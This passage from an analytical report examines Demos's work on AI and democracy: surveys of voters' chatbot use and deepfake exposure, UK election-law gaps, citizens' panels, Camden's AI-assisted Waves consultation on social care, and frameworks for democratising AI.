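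The 20% figure may be somewhat high. People who answer online surveys tend to be comfortable with technology, and weighting by age or past vote does not fully correct for that. "AI search" is also a loose category, since anyone who looked up a polling station on Google might have seen an AI summary. In a University of Strathclyde study of the Scottish election, around 10% of respondents had used AI to research parties or candidates or to check political claims. Only 7% had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, though this rose to 13% among those aged 16 to 24. The two surveys had different samples and questions, and people can use AI for election information without letting it influence their vote.

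The poll's findings on deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings made with AI) need more caution. According to Lepper (2026), 30% said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated content about a politician, and Demos concluded that deepfakes were "already flooding people's social media feeds". Cooke (2026) reported for the Independent that 56% of those who had seen political deepfakes said the content showed its subject negatively.

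A survey can't establish how many deepfakes people saw, because people don't notice the successful ones. They also mistake some genuine but clumsy clips for fakes. If the survey asks about any AI-generated content, the answers will include obvious jokes, which few would consider a threat to democracy.

Survey estimates of how many voters encountered deepfakes depend heavily on how the question is worded. After the 2024 general election, around a quarter of voters told the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, that they had seen or heard a deepfake. In another survey from that election, only about 6% could recall a specific political deepfake. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute cited the 6% figure to MPs in May, in the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). His team had found just 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation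 during the 2024 campaign.

Before the May 2026 elections, the Electoral Commission ran a pilot that searched online content for deepfakes of candidates and false claims about voting. Stockwell told the committee that it had found 10 worrying examples among 900,000 posts. That makes the word "flooding" hard to defend, at least for the kind of deepfake that might change a vote. The count does not show how many people saw the 10 examples. Stockwell also stressed that rare fakes can seriously harm the people they depict, especially the women MPs whose faces appeared in fake pornography.

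### What the law leaves out

Demos sees gaps in both laws that might apply. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, but one that answers only from what it learned in training may fall outside the Act. Ministers promised to close this loophole after people used Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

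In March 2026 the government proposed amending a different bill, on crime and policing, to let ministers bring chatbots under the Act by regulation. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on online safety, objected in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) that nothing of substance supported this very broad power.

Bringing chatbots under the Act would not by itself solve most of the problems Demos found. The Act mainly covers illegal content and the protection of children, and giving an adult the wrong election date falls under neither. Full Fact's *Upgrade the Online Safety Act to safeguard the UK’s democracy* therefore called for changes to the Act. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact told the MPs' committee that large companies should have to assess and reduce risks to elections, with Ofcom checking that they did.

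Election law offers little more against deepfakes. In October 2025 a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the police, who said it did not meet the test for a crime. Mortimer (2026) explains in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the Online Safety Act would probably cover only sexual deepfakes of politicians. A candidate could sue for defamation, but that is expensive, slow and often hopeless against an anonymous account.

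### What Demos proposed

Azzurra Moores, Demos's associate director for information ecosystems, put its case to MPs twice. Parallel Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) dates the first hearing to 18 March, nine days before the chatbot test. So Demos was already campaigning to change election law when it gathered this evidence. That is a reason to look closely at choices such as including Replika, though it does not make the evidence wrong.

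Demos's more modest proposals were amendments to the Representation of the People Bill, the government's election reform. The Jo Cox Foundation's *Representation of the People Bill Second Reading Briefing* (2026) describes a coalition led by Demos, including Full Fact and Transparency International, that wanted Parliament to clarify how existing law applies to deepfakes. Demos and the Labour MP Emily Darlington also proposed a central public library of paid political adverts, where voters could see who funded each one and whom it targeted.

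At the second hearing, on 19 May, the Conservative MP Lewis Cocking complained that none of the witnesses' ideas was radical enough. Moores replied that measures against deepfakes carry "huge risks to free speech", but said that during election periods AI companies should have to make their chatbots accurate, limit their bias and publish more data about how their services work.

A duty of accuracy is practical for election dates, voter ID rules and candidates' names, because chatbots could repeat the official answers. Bias is much harder to regulate. Robinson cites an analysis by Peec AI, a company that studies which names and brands appear in AI answers. The analysis found Reform UK in 88% of the Google AI Overviews it tested on British politics, while ChatGPT mentioned Keir Starmer in only 11% of relevant answers. This might reflect bias or how much people were writing about Reform. A regulator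 would need to decide how often each party ought to appear, and no party would accept a rival's answer. Strict penalties for errors could also lead companies to block election questions, leaving voters to use other sources, which may be better or worse.

The Electoral Commission has concentrated on deepfakes. It developed its detection pilot with a Home Office unit, and a human analyst reviews whatever the software flags before the Commission asks a platform to remove it or refers it to the police. Eichler (2026) reports in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections* that the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said no deepfake had yet meaningfully affected a British election. The pilot covers audio and video, so it would not pick up a chatbot's written mistakes. The Commission also cannot make a platform act. Moores told MPs that the Commission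 had asked X to remove an account spreading election misinformation, but X refused because the account had not broken its rules.

### Where the bill stands

Most of the Representation of the People Bill is about other things. It would lower the voting age to 16, and Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) records that when the bill returned to the Commons on 2 September, MPs considered a clause to stop parties accepting donations in cryptoassets. This has been an obstacle for Demos and its allies, because Parliament accepts only amendments within a bill's scope. Arnold told MPs that officials had rejected an amendment that would have written an elections code for platforms into law. Full Fact reports that Moores told the March hearing that many of the requests were not in scope when the bill was drafted.

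The bill then went to the House of Lords. Nearly fifty peers spoke at its second reading on 14 September, according to *The Representation of the People Bill reaches the Lords* (Harrison, 2026). At the end of November several peers called for a ban on deepfakes of politicians. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited Freeman's case and a fake video in which Catherine Connolly, now Ireland's president, appeared to withdraw from the presidential race. Mortimer reports that the government rejected a ban, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell whether AI made a piece of content.

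This is a good argument against making platforms delete deepfakes automatically, since software would remove some genuine footage and miss some fakes. It is a weaker argument against a criminal offence. Freeman knew he had not defected, and a court could have established that from ordinary evidence, without detection software. It would be harder to find an anonymous creator, who may be abroad, and to protect satire. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, told MPs that platforms had refused police requests to identify people who made deepfakes.

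The bill was still before the Lords in early December. The Commons must agree to any changes that peers make, and the government can try to reverse them there.

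## Public participation in government and in decisions about AI

Demos advised MPs on election law by sending an expert to a committee. It also wants ministers and MPs to take advice from ordinary citizens, chosen by lottery and given time to study a question. It first proposed this in a July 2024 paper with Involve, a charity that specialises in public participation. The first author was Miriam Levin, who had joined Demos through its merger with Engage Britain.

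Levin, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Citizens' White Paper*, argue that Whitehall is too far from everyday life and hears mostly from the "usual suspects". They think ministers could have avoided the failure of a £1.5 billion grant scheme for greener homes by talking to the public and to providers while designing it. The Conservative government launched the scheme in 2020 and scrapped it within six months because few people took it up. The paper's other argument is that people may accept a painful policy more readily if citizens like them helped to choose it. Members of Climate Assembly UK, for example, supported higher prices for people who fly often.

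The method is deliberation, a structured discussion in which citizens weigh evidence and each other's reasons before they decide. It is meant to show what people would think after hearing the facts and the trade-offs, whereas an opinion poll records what they think now, perhaps about something they have never considered.

The evidence that public participation restores trust in politics is weak. Levin and colleagues report that when Westminster City Council ran a participation process on climate change, the share of people who felt listened to rose from 27% to 63%. Those figures come from the report on the process and probably describe the participants, who may well feel listened to after so much attention from their council. To rebuild trust nationally, the process would also have to impress millions of people who didn't take part, most of whom would hear about it from politicians or journalists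 they already distrust.

The paper made nine recommendations to the new Labour government. The most visible were five citizens' panels of 100 people, one for each of Keir Starmer's "missions", and at least three national citizens' assemblies on other difficult subjects. A pool of 2,500 citizens and a central team of experts in Whitehall would support these. Later, civil servants preparing a bill would have to show how they had involved the public or explain why they had not. Levin and colleagues put the first-year cost at £21.9 million to £31.2 million. The higher figure is just under 6% of what civil departments spent on policy research in 2022.

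Politicians would still make the final decision. This answers the objection that a group chosen by lottery has no mandate from voters, but it also lets ministers ignore the group.

Another objection is that most people don't want to spend their free time on policy. The OECD's *Identifying systemic challenges for citizen participation in policymaking* quotes Demos on why governments need to trust the people, but says "24/7 citizen participation" would not help to run a country and is not what citizens want. Involve reported that 63% of those surveyed for the White Paper were willing to take part in policymaking. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, though, and far fewer people respond to a real invitation.

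### What ministers and MPs have taken up

A UK government exercise in 2026 looked much like a panel from the White Paper. The government's *People's Panel on Digital ID* (2026) describes seven workshops, online and in person, at which participants would hear different views and write recommendations. The government planned to choose 100 to 120 people by lottery and to finish on 21 June. Officials did not necessarily get the idea from Demos, because British public bodies were using citizens' panels and assemblies well before 2024.

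In *Your Voice on Immigration* (2026), Demos reports on a project it carried out for the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, with King's College London as a partner. The project brought together 89 people in North Tyneside, Leicester and Renfrewshire, who agreed 13 principles that the committee will use when it examines government policy. The project is close to the White Paper's sixth recommendation, that select committees should involve citizens in their inquiries. Migration was also on the paper's list of suitable topics.

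In both cases, politicians had settled the biggest question before the citizens met. The immigration groups discussed how to reduce work-related immigration, so anyone who thought it should stay the same or rise had to argue against the premise. The digital ID panel could influence the design of a scheme that ministers had already announced. Narrow questions are easier to answer usefully in a few days, but the White Paper argued for involving people "upstream", before policy takes shape, and neither exercise did that for the main choice. The paper's ninth recommendation, an independent body to set standards for such exercises, would help if that body could also challenge the questions put to citizens.

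### The Waves trial

Waves, a trial in local government, is Demos's attempt to involve the many people whom a panel of 100 leaves out. It alternates between large online surveys and a small panel. Demos's *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the "million euro question" as whether AI can help many more citizens to deliberate.

The budget for Waves is €1 million, or about £850,000 according to Fitzrovia News's *Camden Council wants to use AI to help shape decisions* (2025). The money comes from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. Camden Council in London went first, with a consultation on adult social care, which is help with daily life for people who are old, ill or disabled. At the launch, The MJ's *Democracy tech people power* said South Staffordshire would follow, using Waves to prepare for its next local plan. The think tank New Local runs a learning network for other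 councils, and 31 have sent people to its sessions.

The main tools were Remesh's survey software, PSi's platform for spoken discussion, and KnowMore, a new AI research assistant built by CASM Technology. Camden Council's frank account of the trial, *Who Cares?* (2026), says that Demos chose the tools without the council's involvement. CASM Technology grew out of Demos's digital unit, so it would be useful to know how Demos compared it with other suppliers. Google did not require anyone to use its technology, and Camden's pilot used none.

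### From the first question to the final vote

The consultation opened on 22 September 2025. Camden asked residents aged 16 and over what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. By 26 October more than 1,200 people had submitted 2,235 priorities, taking 11 minutes on average. After giving an answer, each person saw a random selection of other people's answers and agreed or disagreed with them.

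Remesh then uses an algorithm to predict how people would have voted on answers they never saw, and so which answers would win the widest agreement. Camden discarded these predictions because the company did not resolve the council's technical questions about the feature. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), a companion report on the policy findings, says the project team analysed the data with help from council data staff. They grouped the answers into ten themes.

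Nearly 800 people from the survey had said they might do more. The Sortition Foundation, which runs civic lotteries, then picked 50 of them for a panel meant to resemble the borough's population, and 41 took part in three online sessions in late November and early December. They listened to experts on Zoom, then moved to PSi to discuss and rank the ten themes. They ranked choice and control first, followed by affordable care with fair funding.

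The panel also proposed 142 actions, which council staff merged into 71, and PSi handled these badly. PSi splits people into small groups, gives each group some of the ideas and drops the least popular after each round. With 71 ideas, it allowed ten minutes a round and had cut the list to four by the last one. Not every participant discussed every idea. The most popular action was for the council to bring more care in-house, but Camden Council says the exercise "lacked sufficient rigor" and that ranking the actions was premature.

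In January and February 2026 the council published a summary and surveyed the whole borough on what the panel should consider next. Of the 1,123 people who started the survey, 564 finished it. Thirty of the 41 panel members then returned for 12 hours of discussion, this time only on Zoom. They wrote five sets of "expectations", one each for individuals, the community, care workers, the council and central government. The panel had decided that 73% support would count as consensus, and each set won between 83% and 97%, or 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted.

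AI did much less of this work than the plan had suggested:

| Step | The software's intended job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Remesh predicts which answers would win wide agreement | Camden discarded the predictions, and staff grouped the answers |
| Panel discussions | PSi runs discussions with few facilitators and analyses them | Staff still had to facilitate and to check the analysis |
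| Panel research | KnowMore answers questions from a fixed set of trusted documents | Hardly anyone used it |
| Second survey | Remesh collects comments on the summary | More than 550 residents commented |
| Final sessions | Zoom runs the polls | Residents wrote the expectations and voted on them |

So the trial provides little evidence on whether AI can help more people deliberate. It does show that a council can attract more than 1,500 people to a conversation about social care, though the council used bus shelter adverts, leaflets, emails, a recorded message on its phone line and a £1,000 prize draw to do so. Camden Council concludes that it is possible to "scale deliberation" to more than a thousand residents. That is generous, because most of them filled in a short survey. Only 41 people heard evidence and argued about it, and that number fell to 30, whereas the White Paper's own panels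 were to have 100 members each.

New Local's *A digital approach to reimagining democracy* promised that Waves would also cost less and be less complex than traditional deliberation. Camden had £31,500 to deliver its project, or about £21 for each participant, but that figure excludes reporting, evaluation and the time of Camden's and Demos's staff. The savings should have appeared in staff time, but PSi did not remove the need for facilitators.

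### Who took part

More than 1,500 people responded, which is a lot for a council consultation but under 1% of Camden's roughly 210,000 residents. The council wanted to hear from people outside the system, and in some ways the mix was better than usual. In the first survey, 59% had never taken part in a council decision before, and 64% had never used care services.

Women made up 67% of participants and men 29%, even though men were one of the groups the council had set out to reach. Just over half of participants rented from the council, whereas about a third of Camden households live in social housing of any kind. One likely reason is that the council emailed its tenants and leaseholders directly.

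Demos tries to correct for a lopsided survey by choosing panel members by lottery and paying them the London Living Wage. A lottery can correct for sex, age or ethnicity, but not for interest in the subject if everyone in the draw has already answered a survey about it and asked to do more. The panel also became less varied as people left. Judging by the percentages, the number of Asian members appears to have fallen from seven to four and of Black members from five to three, groups so small that one person's absence can remove a point of view.

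An online process also excludes some people. Camden offered help with devices in libraries and community centres, but almost nobody used it during the second survey. Nobody may have needed help, or those who did may never have heard about the consultation. Some panel members found the technology a barrier, while others could take part only because the process was online.

### Whether summaries lose minority views

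Suppose that each of 1,200 residents votes on ten of the 2,235 answers. Each answer then gets five or six real votes, and the software has to predict more than 99% of the possible ones. A group that makes up 5% of participants will together have voted on only about one answer in four. For the rest, the software has to predict the group's votes from those of people who resemble its members in other ways. If it then ranks answers by general agreement, a need that is urgent for a few people and irrelevant to most will rank near the bottom even when the predictions are correct.

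Camden dropped the predictions, so the trial did not test this danger. Demos set up an AI ethics board to oversee how the programme bought and used these tools, and staff checked PSi's AI analysis by hand. Such checks can catch an invented or misattributed opinion but are less likely to catch a missing one, unless somebody goes back to the original answers.

People leave out minority views too. In the panel's early discussions, a gay resident described hostile attitudes from care workers and worried about being open with them. Camden Council quotes the remark under "choice and control". When the panel later wrote its expectations of care workers, it asked for respect for people's cultural backgrounds but did not mention sexuality. Such omissions tend to happen, even without an algorithm, when a group has limited time and needs wording that nearly everyone can support. The council admits that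 some groups ran out of time to settle disagreements, and it calls the expectations a starting place.

A simple safeguard would be to publish a minority report beside the consensus, listing concerns that few people raised but that would seriously affect those people. AI might be quite good at finding these in thousands of answers if asked to look for rare concerns instead of common ones.

### What the council did with the result

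On 6 July 2026 the findings went to Camden's cabinet, the group of senior councillors who run the council. The resolution, which opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026) reproduces, "noted" the report and the residents' expectations. The cabinet also agreed to promote the findings nationally and suggested a debate at full council, but it did not change any policy on care.

The officers' paper for the meeting, also called *We Care* (2026), says that the law did not require the consultation and that the cabinet was not making a formal decision. It puts the extra cost at about £3,500 and says anything more expensive would need a new business case. The next steps do not include the panel's favourite action, bringing more care in-house.

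Camden will use the findings in a new care strategy, which its cabinet expects to approve during 2027. The council also said it would improve its information about care from summer 2026. This is probably where residents had the most influence. Most of the actions residents proposed were things the council already did, which showed how little people knew about its services. The council promised to bring participants back in the autumn to tell them what had happened, and to send the findings to Louise Casey's national commission on social care.

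Demos would not object to the lack of a binding vote, since the White Paper leaves decisions with elected politicians. But the paper also says organisers should promise participants a definite level of influence. A firmer promise in Camden would have been a deadline for the council to accept or reject each expectation residents had of it, with reasons. Residents could then have judged whether the exercise was worth their time.

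In the final evaluation, 93% of participants thought the outcome fairly reflected the discussions, and 83% said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. These figures cover the 30 people who stayed to the end and exclude the 11 who had left. Camden Council, however, still prefers in-person or mixed methods to fully digital ones. In future it will look for open-source tools where possible, meaning tools whose code anyone can inspect and adapt.

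### Four meanings of democratising AI

Waves uses AI to help people take part in politics. Demos has also asked how people could have more control over AI. The framework comes from Elizabeth Seger, who set it out with Aviv Ovadya and others in *Democratising AI* (2023), before joining Demos. AI companies often say that they are democratising the technology, and Seger and her co-authors found that the phrase can mean four different things:

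- **Use:** more people can use AI. A free chatbot that needs no technical training is an example.
- **Development:** more people can build or adapt it, as when programmers outside the big companies improve a model's Welsh.
- **Benefits:** more people share in the money it makes. Demos's proposal to extend the Digital Services Tax to AI services would do this if the revenue paid for public services.
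- **Governance:** more people help decide what companies and governments may do with it, for instance through a citizens' assembly on AI rules.

Progress on one of these can happen without progress on the others. For example, a company can give a billion people access to a chatbot and still make every important decision about it in private.

Open models affect development, use and benefits differently. A developer releases a model openly by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. This helps development most, because outsiders can change the model without asking permission. It also helps use to some extent, but running a large model requires expensive computers that most people and many universities don't have. The effect on benefits is mixed, because small firms save on fees but the companies that rent out computing power may collect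 much of the gain.

Open release can even be a step backwards for governance. The developer alone decides to publish, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If a citizens' assembly later concluded that the model should not help people make weapons, the government would have no single company to instruct. Supporters of openness reply that outsiders can examine an open model and need not depend on a few suppliers. Camden's experience with Remesh partly supports this, because the council's data staff could have looked for their own answers if the prediction software had been open.

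Seger's position was between the two camps. In 2023 she and others at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly, and that developers should look for other ways to get the benefits of open release. She and Bessie O'Dell wrote *Open Horizons* at Demos the following year. *Open Horizons* treats openness as a matter of degree, because a developer can publish some parts of a system and keep others back. Both papers date from an earlier stage of the debate, and Seger has since left Demos.

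In 2024, Levin and colleagues listed AI among the subjects suited to public deliberation. They suggested that citizens could consider what limits would keep it safe and ethical, and thought that such subjects about the future carried less political risk than most. Public rows over deepfakes and chatbots since then make their view of the risk look dated, but also strengthen the case for consulting the public about AI.

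Camden tried this on a small scale in July 2025, before the care consultation began, when it held two workshops at which residents saw several AI tools and suggested conditions for the council's use of them. Residents worried about accuracy, environmental costs and whether the council would be open about what it was doing, but they supported a trial. Demos had announced Remesh and PSi as partners the month before, so residents had little say over which AI the council used, though they could influence how it was used.

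### AI and the devolution of power

Demos's latest work on AI in local government aims to persuade the state to change. In August 2026 Andy Burnham announced a Digital Devolution programme to help England's regional mayors and their authorities use data and AI. The Government Digital Service's *Supporting devolution through digital, data and AI* (2026) says the authorities' main complaint was that public bodies serving the same residents can't easily share information. The service, which leads government work on technology, will help the authorities write data-sharing agreements, train staff and bring in AI engineers. It is also preparing a two-year strategy to accompany a white paper on devolution.

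Demos published *Digital Devolution*, by Joe Martin and Jess Sargeant, on 12 November 2026. It examines how "narratives", the stories that ministers and officials tell about reform, could help the move to a more digital and less centralised state. Its main source was a full-day workshop that Demos ran with the Government Digital Service.

A shared story may help officials in different departments work toward the same goals. It will not settle who is liable when two councils share a resident's records, or whether a mayor may refuse a system that Whitehall has chosen. The workshop also seems at odds with the White Paper. Demos lists its participants as civil servants, think tank staff and people from the digital and AI sectors, who sound rather like the "usual suspects" the White Paper described in 2024. It would have been worth inviting the residents whose data the authorities want to share.

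*Work in Progress* (2026), a guest paper that Demos published in October, gives a broader account of how democracies might use AI. It was written by Geoff Mulgan, who co-founded Demos, and Alex Fischer of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network, and does not represent the think tank's own position. Mulgan and Fischer collect more than 50 democratic experiments from over 25 countries and argue that many democratic practices are still stuck in the nineteenth century. They treat democracy as a system of connected functions, including elections, scrutiny, public services and citizen participation, each of which can be improved. On AI, they want governments to invest in "cognitive infrastructure", meaning ways for a society to pool its people's knowledge and use it to make better decisions.
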